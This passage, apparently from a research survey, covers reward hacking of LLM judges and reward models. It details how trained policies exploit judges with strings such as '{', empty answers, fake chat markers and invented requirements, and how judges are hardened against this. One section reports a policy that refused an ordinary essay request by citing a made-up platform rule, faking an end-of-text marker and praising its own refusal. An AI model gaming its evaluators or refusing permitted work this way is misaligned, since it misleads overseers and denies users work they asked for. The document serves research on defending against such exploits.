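| Qwen3.6-35B | not measured | "{" 84.7%, "Thought process:" 3.2% |

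To make the policy write these strings, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the strings. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the rates among the strings, so that each string made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

The rotation separates the two factors in the formula. A judge accepts "{" equally often whichever version it grades, but the three versions write "{" at very different rates. If FPR alone determined which pattern a policy exploits, policies trained against the same judge would always exploit the same pattern.

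Before training, the researchers sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of problems and recorded how often it wrote each pattern. Then they trained each policy for 300 steps.

### What predicted the first exploit

Of the 36 main runs, 33 used seeded policies and three used a policy fine-tuned the same way but without the strings. Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36. The table compares four ways of predicting the outcome. Its last column, which covers the 24 runs with the first four judges, gives the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would score 50%.

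| Prediction based on | First exploited pattern named correctly | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | cannot distinguish patterns | 37.9% |

FPR alone does well in the last column, so testing a judge with fixed strings is a reasonable way to find patterns that could cause trouble. It is much worse at identifying which pattern a policy will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest frequency.

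Judges' ordinary accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which ones the policy would exploit. In training on hard problems, all three versions of the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier, but only one exploited its less accurate base model.

No policy exploited xVerify. Its highest FPR was 0.4%, so even a pattern that made up 4% of a policy's answers would have had an exposure of only about 0.04. This fits the formula, but it is weak evidence about other tricks, because the researchers counted only exploits of the 14 known types.

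The level of 1.92 came from runs with the first four judges in the table. Lyu and colleagues checked it on the other three and found that it correctly separated runs with exploitation from those without in eight of nine cases. The exception was a run against General-Verifier, in which the model did not adopt a pattern with an exposure of 2.74.

The level isn't a general safety limit, partly because it depends on the length of the runs. Exploited patterns had typically been rewarded a few hundred times before the exploit registered, which happened at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the exposure. That would be around step 85 at an exposure of 3.2 and around step 280, nearly the end of the run, at an exposure of 1. Weaker patterns might therefore be exploited in longer training, but they might also disappear from the policy's answers first, as seeded strings tended to do unless the judge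 accepted them.

### Later exploits and blocked patterns

Seeded strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two seeded patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the model would exploit one pattern and either FPR or frequency predicted it would exploit the other. In all six runs, the model came to exploit the pattern that exposure predicted.

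One of these runs used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge:

| | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2.46% | 0.66% |
| Judge's FPR | 69% | 86% |
| Exposure | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Exploit registered | step 40 | step 50 |

The policy exploited "{" first, even though the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often. By the end of training, "Thought process:" had replaced "{". The same thing happened in a repeat run, where the second exploit appeared at step 170.

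The switch happens because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Early in training, most of the other answers are honest attempts at hard problems, and the judge rejects most of them. Both strings therefore score above average, and training reinforces the one that the policy writes more often faster. Once "{" fills most of each group, the average reward is close to 0.69, and "{" no longer scores above it. "Thought process:" earns 0.86, so training still reinforces it if the policy still writes it.

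Exposure therefore predicts the first exploit, while the false positive rate is more informative about the next one. In all six of the study's runs where a later exploit appeared, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

Blocking a known exploit does not stop exploitation either. In four further runs, a program rejected one pattern, much as a developer might patch a flaw. In two of the runs, it blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, which did not change the pattern the policy came to exploit. In the other two, it blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before, and the policy exploited a different one with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs, and FPR alone in none.

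### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 did not spread on easy ones.

The number of rewarded exploits doesn't explain this difference, but the size of each reward under GRPO does. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. The average reward is then q, and an accepted answer is 1 − q above it. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(8q(1−q)/7), so the advantage of an accepted answer is

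√(7(1−q)/(8q))

The larger an answer's advantage, the more training raises its probability. Early in training, the judges that accepted worthless answers accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. The table shows the advantage at two values in these ranges. The last row is for a string that the judge accepts 63% of the time, such as "{" when the judge is R1-Distill-Verifier.

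| | Hard problems (q = 0.20) | Easy problems (q = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | +1.87 | +0.69 |
| Rejected answer | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| String accepted 63% of the time, on average | +1.01 | −0.04 |

An accepted exploit is worth nearly three times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. A rejected exploit is also penalized more on an easy problem, because most of the other answers in the group earn the reward. On balance, the "{" gains nothing on easy problems, where a genuine attempt is slightly more likely to earn the reward. A string accepted 90% of the time would still gain on easy problems, but less than a third as much as on hard ones.

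When Lyu and colleagues included this average advantage in their prediction, the figure in the last column of the earlier comparison rose from 97.4% to 99.3%, mostly because the new measure ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. The gap would remain, because the advantage of an accepted answer would then be 1 − q, which is 0.80 on the hard problems and 0.35 on the easy ones.

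The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The judges' acceptance rates differed by about as much on problems from one dataset alone, but the researchers didn't train policies on a single dataset to confirm the effect.

### How far these results apply

All of these runs used one small policy model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps of GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs that showed exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent of each other.

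The most important limitation is seeding, because the policy learned to write exactly the strings that the researchers had tested on the judge. In ordinary training, a policy may find a different wording that the judge accepts far more or less often, or a trick that nobody has listed. For example, the 7B policy of Huang and colleagues started writing single symbols and gibberish without any seeding.

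A developer could easily copy this check by sampling a few thousand answers from the policy before training, picking out the worthless ones and submitting them to the judge. In this setup, a pattern that never appeared in 4,000 samples would have an exposure of at most about 0.19. The harder part is recognising a worthless answer of an unfamiliar kind, as the next experiment illustrates.

### Two verifiers that changed places

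Li and colleagues also trained policies against some of the judges they had tested with strings from their automated search. Their main policy, the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to MATH problems per step for 500 steps, or 8,000 per run. When the judge was the general model Qwen3-30B, they counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

| Judge | FPR with found strings, MATH | Highest FPR on any dataset | Collapsed training runs |
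|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | 3.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | 99.8% | none |

The verifier that had looked safest failed in every run, while Omni-Judge, which had rates near 100% on three of the four datasets, never failed.

In runs where the policy often submitted solutions that broke off or never stated an answer, General-Verifier supplied the missing answers itself and accepted wrong answers in about half of the 8,000 outputs per run. The found strings could not have revealed this weakness, because none of them was an unfinished solution.

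The detectors used by Lyu and colleagues would also miss an unfinished solution, because they never classify a response with real mathematical work as one of the 14 patterns. The runs against General-Verifier could therefore have contained uncounted cases of the same exploit. But General-Verifier was 98.8% accurate on ordinary answers in that study, so it can't have been approving wrong solutions in general. The policy's output limit and the prompt may both affect how often the exploit occurs.

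Omni-Judge was safe for a different reason. The strings that fool it mostly imitate chat markers, and the 0.5B policy never wrote them. Omni-Judge rejected the empty, degenerate and ordinary wrong answers that the policy did write. So Li and colleagues draw no conclusion from these runs about which version of Omni-Judge would best resist manipulation. A policy that sometimes produces chat markers could get a different result.

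The result may also depend on how the researchers extracted the judge's verdict. Omni-Judge accepted many blank answers when Zhao and colleagues let it write out its report. If the training runs instead took the verdict from the first token, they may have removed a weakness that the policy would otherwise have found. Such a policy can learn to submit blank answers. In the runs against Qwen3-30B on MATH and on school arithmetic, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were completely empty.

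Those empty answers are another case where a list of strings found by search missed an exploit that emerged in training. The search found hundreds of strings that fool Qwen3-30B, but it only considered strings of one to seven tokens, so it could not have found the empty answer, the exploit the policy used most. The policy also produced some of the chat imitations that the search had found, but far less often.

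Whether a model exploits a weakness also depends partly on chance. Li and colleagues trained the same policy against Qwen3-30B ten times on school arithmetic, changing only the random seed. One run ended with 5,629 wrongly accepted answers and another with 25, and the median was 86. A single run without a collapse is therefore little evidence that the next run will avoid one.

A stronger policy may rely less on exploits. With a 7B policy, three runs on MATH produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongly accepted answers, all below the threshold for a collapse. That policy could solve more of the problems, so it had more correct answers that were rewarded to learn from. The counts for every policy are approximate because they depend on a simple text and number comparison to identify which answers were really correct.

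### Reasoning judges for open-ended tasks

All of these judges had a reference answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied requests that have none, such as writing an essay. They compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score directly.

The experiment used the same basic design as Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimisation. A strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold" judge and scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores, and policies were then trained on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests but was not used directly in their training.

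Most policies trained with judges that scored directly eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7B to 14B parameters. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it either.

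The gold judge's scores for policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising to very high levels. Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked.

In one example, a user requested at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The model in training refused, citing a supposed platform policy against writing text. It then added a line suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented rule banning exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 examples they inspected.

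The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, because policies had produced similar outputs in earlier trials. Several further changes aimed at this strategy also failed to stop gpt-oss-120b from rewarding it.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's much stronger o3. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%.

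Both kinds of judge led to reward hacking. The gold judge's scores exposed it in policies trained on direct scores, because the gold judge didn't have the weaknesses those policies exploited. The policy trained on a reasoning judge exploited a weakness that the gold judge shared, so only reading the answers revealed the hacking. The gold judge's high scores for this policy are therefore not evidence that reasoning judges produce better policies.

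### Why the reasoning judges shared the gold judge's weakness

The reasoning judges had learned through distillation to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. To test how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained other judges without distillation or with shorter reasoning. The table shows agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means perfect agreement. "RL only" judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning on the scores alone.

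| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| *Direct score* | | |
| 14B | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| *Reasoning, RL only* | | |
| 4B | 85.1 | never high |
| 8B | 86.0 | never high |
| *Reasoning, distilled* | | |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | worst of the distilled judges |
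| 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | better, but below the two full versions on average |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | very high |
| 8B, full reasoning | 89.3 | very high |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet policies exploited it in a way that the gold judge detected. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement but had opposite results in training.

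A plausible explanation for the high scores is that distillation passed on the gold judge's reasoning patterns, including its tendency to accept an invented rule, so a policy that learned to exploit the small judge also exploited the large one. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the scores, since the judges trained by reinforcement learning also reasoned. Distillation can't fully explain them either, because the same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which was not the source of the distilled reasoning.

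The starting policy also mattered. Policies that began as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did much worse on the public benchmark than the one from Llama, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Chat models already refuse requests occasionally, so the Llama policy may have found this exploit without seeding because refusals were among its normal answers. This is only a guess, since the researchers did not measure how often each policy refused before training.

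### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained judges to compare two answers and pick the better one. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Comparing eight answers this way required many more judgements than scoring each answer once, and training took about six times as long.

Again, the policy trained on the direct judge exploited it in a way the gold judge detected, while the policy trained on the reasoning judge scored highly with both the reasoning judge and the gold judge. The second policy scored 90.8% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its technical prompts, compared with 86.8% for o3 on the technical prompts.

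The model used tricks that suited the new format: it wrote false end-of-text markers, repeatedly praised its own answer, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that its answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the competing answer down for ignoring them.

The length of a training run affects whether such strategies appear. With the judges that scored single answers, the gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, then much faster, which suggests that the policies found an effective strategy only then. A developer who had stopped this experiment at step 600 would have seen a steadily improving policy and a reasoning judge that appeared to be working. Step counts aren't directly comparable across experiments, because the number of answers per step and other settings vary.

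## Making judges harder to fool, and how far it carries over

Developers can harden a judge model by training it on attacks that fool it. They can also have several judges vote, or clean up an answer before the judge reads it. A defence usually works against the attack it was designed for, so the harder test is whether it also works against other attacks and on other judges.

### Adding worthless answers to the training data

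Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM by extending the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM. They picked 20,000 of those examples at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. In one example, the first sentence is a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some students' donations. It restates the task without answering it, so it can't match the reference answer. The researchers labelled all 20,000 sentences "NO" and added them to the original data.

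The loss is the same as for Multi-sub RM, with a second sum for the added examples:

L = −Σ_original log P(y | q, o, a*) − Σ_added log P(NO | q, o, a*)

Once the judge reliably rejects the added sentences, those sentences have almost no further effect on training.

Master-RM accepted almost none of the ten trivial strings. The improvement extended beyond opening sentences to blanks and colons, although the added examples included no blanks or lone punctuation marks. On NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM made most of its errors, the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank and from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon. However, Master-RM did only slightly better than Multi-sub RM against strings from an automated search.

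Adding so many rejections could have made the judge too strict. To check this, Zhao and colleagues collected ordinary answers to 2,500 questions and compared Master-RM's verdicts with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa was 0.91, the same as for Multi-sub RM. On 500 answers that people had graded, it was 0.90. The judge might also have learned to reject anything short, because every added example was a single sentence. But Li and colleagues found that it accepted 99.75% of short correct answers.

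### One recipe on three judges

Li and colleagues tried to make three judges harder to fool by training them on the strings their search had found. For each judge, they built 10,000 training examples. Half were correct answers with casual openings such as "So we get". The other half were wrong, split roughly equally among found strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and plausible solutions containing a found string. They trained a small set of added weights and left each judge's original weights unchanged.

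Li and colleagues trained each judge on strings found on models from its own family, then tested it on strings found on other families. In the first recipe, they drew the training strings at random. In the second, they sorted the strings into nine classes, such as imitated chat headers and ordinary short text, and drew equally often from each class. The table gives ensemble FPRs averaged over four datasets.

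| Judge | Strings tested | Before | Random draw | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | used in training | 99.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | unseen | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Multi-sub RM | used in training | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Multi-sub RM | unseen | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Omni-Judge | used in training | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Omni-Judge | unseen | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |

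The random draw worked very well for Qwen3-30B. Omni-Judge learned to reject every string it trained on, but it became no better at rejecting unseen ones. A developer who tested it only on the training strings would have thought the problem was solved.

The average for Omni-Judge hides large differences between datasets. The next table shows its FPR on unseen strings after training with different sets of strings.

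| Training strings | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 23.3% | 62.3% | 34.0% | 30.4% |
| 265 found strings, random draw | 2.3% | 14.7% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 32.3% |
| 265 found strings, balanced classes | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Ten trivial strings | 1.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 36.0% | 15.0% |

The random draw helped on MATH and GSM8K, but it doubled the rate on the multi-subject questions. Nearly all the errors there came from strings that imitate the heading for the reference answer in the judge's prompt. Only two of Omni-Judge's 265 training strings were of this kind. A random draw would use one of these two strings in about 13 of the 1,666 training examples that consisted of a string alone, while the balanced draw uses one in about 185.

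Li and colleagues describe the last row as Master-RM's recipe, but Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on 20,000 different opening sentences and deliberately left out the ten trivial strings. The row therefore isn't evidence of how Master-RM's training would work on a Llama-based judge. It does show that ten simple strings can protect Omni-Judge better than 265 strings drawn at random.

### Variety and number

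To separate the effect of the strings' variety from that of their number, Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on smaller selections of its 265 strings. They spread all but one of these selections as widely as possible across the classes. The remaining one contained the ten strings that had worked on the most problems.

| Training strings | FPR on unseen strings | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
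| 5, from five classes | 1.3% | 16.5% |
| 10, from all nine classes | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 20, spread across classes | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| 50, spread across classes | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 10 most widely effective | 98.2% | 0.0% |

The comparison between the two sets of ten strings is the best evidence that variety helps. Both sets came from the same source, but the FPR was 4.0% after training on the varied set and 98.2% after training on the most effective strings. A judge trained on only a few kinds of attack can learn to recognise only those.

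Five strings produced the lowest false positive rate, but the judge then rejected about one correct answer in six, so a policy trained with it would miss that share of the rewards it earned. Ten strings avoided this problem.

Training on more strings made the judge worse because the rarer kinds of attack became a smaller part of the training. Five of the nine classes contain at most two strings each, so a longer list has to draw its extra strings from the larger classes. Two of those larger classes supplied 41 of the 50 strings.

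Lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, though. The full set of 265 strings is even more lopsided than the 50, with the two largest classes making up 87% of it rather than 82%. Yet training on a random draw from the full set left an FPR of 32.3%, compared with 99.9% after training on the 50. Omni-Judge's FPR without any hardening was 30.4%, so training on the 50 strings made it much worse. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these results may come from an unlucky run.

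The same sweep on Multi-sub RM gave rates between 0.5% and 1.0% for all four sizes. Its training strings were more evenly mixed, and it was already robust, so there was little left to improve. The evidence that variety helps therefore comes mainly from one judge.

Balancing the strings across arbitrary groups doesn't work either. Li and colleagues used two clustering algorithms to form the groups, and Omni-Judge's FPR on unseen strings rose to 96.8% and 99.6%. One algorithm put 248 of the 265 strings into a single group. The other formed 11 groups of more similar size, but it sorted the strings by features such as language and formatting, which have little to do with how the strings fool the judge. Balancing seems to need someone who already knows the main kinds of attack, and a kind that nobody has listed gets no special weight.

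### What happens to correct answers

After training with the full set of strings, all three judges accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers. However, those answers had the same short form as the correct training examples, so the test provides little evidence about how the judges handle long solutions.

The found strings appeared only in training examples labelled wrong, so a judge could also learn the shortcut of rejecting any answer that contains one. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave a hardened Omni-Judge wrong answers without any strings. It accepted only 9 of 11,400 on MATH, which shows that it still recognises ordinary mistakes. A better test for the shortcut would add the strings to correct answers and count how many the judge rejects. This matters because a policy may well write a correct solution that contains stray formatting.

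### New strings and new training runs

Li and colleagues repeated their search on two general models with a different random seed and found 3,954 strings that they had not found on those models in the first search.

| Hardened judge | FPR, earlier unseen strings | FPR, new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, random draw | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, balanced classes | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, random draw | 0.5% | 8.8% |
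| Qwen3-30B, random draw | 0.4% | 10.3% |

Balanced training still gave Omni-Judge a large advantage. The increases for the two Qwen-based judges may only reflect the new set being several times larger. Li and colleagues don't report results for the original judges on the new strings. Qwen3-30B almost certainly benefited, because earlier sets fooled the original on almost every problem. Multi-sub RM averaged only 6.2% in the main comparison before any hardening, so its 8.8% doesn't show whether the extra training helped.

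Running the search on the hardened judges themselves turned up nothing that fooled Omni-Judge or Qwen3-30B, although the search had worked poorly on Omni-Judge even before hardening. On the hardened Multi-sub RM, 18 of 685 candidates succeeded. Fifteen of these imitated the prompt's heading for the reference answer and supplied a false reference, and one was actually a correct answer.

The strongest evidence for hardening comes from on-policy tests. Li and colleagues repeated their training runs against Qwen3-30B with the hardened version as the judge. They again counted a run as collapsed when the judge had wrongly accepted 200 answers.

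| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| *MATH* | | |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median number of wrong answers accepted | 168 | 40 |
| Policy's answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| *School arithmetic* | | |
| Collapsed runs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median number of wrong answers accepted | 86 | 17 |
| Policy's answers that were correct | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The protection also extended to empty answers, which were not among the strings used for hardening. Across the 20 runs, the number the judge accepted fell from 11,594 to 74. By contrast, when a simple rule blocked the first exploit in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the policy soon found another. Training on many kinds of worthless answer may teach the judge something more general than a rule against one pattern, though the two experiments used different judges and policies.

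Even with the hardened judge, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs. These runs used the random draw, so they provide no evidence for balancing the classes. The two recipes had already worked equally well on Qwen3-30B.

### Training a reward model against an attacker

A preference reward model gives no yes or no to flip, so an attacker needs a different target. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second one scores poorly. The attacking policy's reward is

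R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target model's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ sets how much the second score counts. The reward applies only if R₁ is above the target's average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the policy gets a much lower reward. Suppose λ is 2. An answer that both models score at 2 earns −2, while an answer with scores of 1.5 and −2 earns 5.5. The policy therefore looks for answers on which the two models disagree sharply.

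Disagreement alone isn't a reliable sign of a bad answer. In a test that used a stronger reward model's scores to measure quality, the size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers.

The attack worked on three large reward models that ranked highly at the time. Human annotators judged it successful in 100% of the sampled pairs for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer of attacks involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, so a developer can't assume that examples collected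 from one reward model will expose the flaws of another.

To make a reward model harder to fool, researchers paired each attack answer with an ordinary answer, marked the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. They retrained the model from scratch, attacked it again, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

They then trained policies against 8B reward models hardened this way. The policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. This is a better test than repeating the attack, because these policies were trained only to raise their scores, without being directed towards the known flaws.

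Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs were too similar and the reward model learned them too narrowly, which would fit the results for Omni-Judge. The method also triples the compute needed, from 224 to 672 GPU hours in their setup. And because it relies on the second reward model to find the first one's mistakes, it will miss any mistake that both models make.

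### When protection against one attack fails against another

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) focused their experiment on this question in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search model: retrievers, which find documents for a query, and rerankers, which sort those documents by relevance. All three score text, so the researchers could apply mostly the same attacks and defences to each.

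The table shows the results for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B. In the first three attacks, a program edits a rejected answer step by step until it scores higher than the preferred one. "Crude edits" are typing errors and repeated, missing or swapped words. "Guided swaps" use the model's gradients to choose replacements, and "natural swaps" use a language model to choose words that fit the context. The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

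| Trained against | Crude edits | Guided swaps | Natural swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All three, plus small numerical changes | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against guided swaps greatly reduced their success, but natural swaps still worked 97.0% of the time. Even the combined training barely lowered that rate, though it raised the average number of edits an attack needed from 49 to 83. The attacker in this test could make hundreds of edits, far more than most real attackers would need, so the number of edits is more useful here than the success rate.

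Protection sometimes carried over badly between attacks on search models. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reranker against crude edits, attacks using unrelated sentences succeeded slightly more often, rising from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training it against unrelated sentences made guided swaps a little more effective. Protection carried over better in reward models, where every kind of training in the table gave some protection against every attack. The general warning that defences don't transfer is therefore too strong for these reward models, although protection was usually much weaker against attacks that the training didn't cover.

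Tamber and colleagues also trained 8B policies against reward models with and without the combined training. Another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the policies' answers. It preferred those from the policy whose reward model had the combined training in 46% to 47% of cases, and the other policy's in 39% to 43%, depending on the settings. The gain is small but consistent across four comparisons. Some of it could reflect flaws that Gemini, as a judge model itself, shares with the reward models.

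### Panels of judges

Voting is a different approach, because it leaves each judge's weaknesses in place and relies on the other judges to outvote it. Suppose three judges each accept a worthless string on 20% of problems. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them accept it is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the majority is wrong about half as often as a single judge. Now suppose that one problem in ten fools all three judges at once. On the remaining problems they err independently, just often enough to keep each judge's total at 20%.

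| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Majority accepts | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| All three accept | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20.0% |

Shared errors do the most harm when an answer needs all three votes to be accepted. If the judges' errors were independent, this rule would be an excellent defence, though it would also reject more correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 95% of correct answers, only 86% of correct answers get all three votes.

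Independence doesn't help if most of the judges are easily fooled. In Zhao and colleagues' test on the multi-subject questions, "Thought process:" fooled Llama-3-70B 73.0% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67.0% and GPT-4o 28.9%. If their errors were independent, a majority of the three would still accept it on 61% of questions, more than twice the rate for GPT-4o alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent real judges are, using nine LLMs from seven developers on three language tasks. In two of them (MNLI and SNLI), the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it picks the more plausible of two explanations. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. A fourth test used preference pairs from RewardBench.

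Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, n is the number of effective votes, and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. As more judges with the same correlation are added, n approaches 1/φ, so a panel of any size would have fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

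| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did clearly worse than its best member on three of the four tasks. That comparison is slightly unfair, since a developer without the right answers wouldn't know which judge was best. But giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

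Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the average from 0.39 to 0.46.

Kohli measured ordinary mistakes, many of them on questions where people also disagree. Judges' errors under attack may be more or less correlated than those mistakes. The evidence on attacks is mixed. Answers designed to fool one large reward model rarely fooled another, so a panel might reject them. But the trivial strings fool many general-purpose models, so a panel of those would probably accept them too.

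Training makes the problem harder. A policy trained against a panel of judges earns a reward only for text that wins the vote, so it will tend to drop tricks that work on one judge and keep those that work on most of them. Bukharin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which combining reward models slowed reward hacking without preventing it. In their own experiments, a single hardened reward model did at least as well as the combinations they tried.

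### Cleaning the input

Cleaning an answer before the judge sees it can be enough if the harmful text has no legitimate place in an answer and a program can recognise it. Chat markers are the best example, since a maths solution never needs them. A program can delete them without retraining the judge or changing the meaning of an honest answer.

Omni-Judge is the most promising candidate for this defence. Its FPR fell almost to zero when Li and colleagues removed strings with markers, speaker labels or verdict words from the test. But they removed whole strings, while a cleaning program would delete only the marker, so a string that combines a chat marker with the word "yes" would still reach the judge as "yes". Cleaning is likely to help, but Li and colleagues didn't test it on Omni-Judge.

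Cleaning the text of solutions can't protect a judge that ordinary text can fool. It made no difference to Qwen3-30B, which accepts a common English word followed by a comma as a complete answer. Deleting every such word would ruin legitimate solutions, and even "{" is needed in mathematics to write sets, so a judge with this weakness needs retraining or replacement.

The fake reference headings that still fooled the hardened Multi-sub RM fall somewhere in between. A program can remove exact copies of the prompt's headings, but the policy might find a different wording with the same effect. Passing the answer to the judge in a separate field that can't be confused with the rest of the prompt would be more thorough. Li and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

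A program can reject empty answers without a judge. This check takes almost no compute and would have stopped most of the false rewards in the runs against Qwen3-30B, at least until the policy found another exploit. General-Verifier's mistakes with unfinished solutions are harder to prevent, because the submission contains nothing suspicious to delete. Rejecting any solution without a stated final answer would at least ensure that the verifier has something to compare with the reference.
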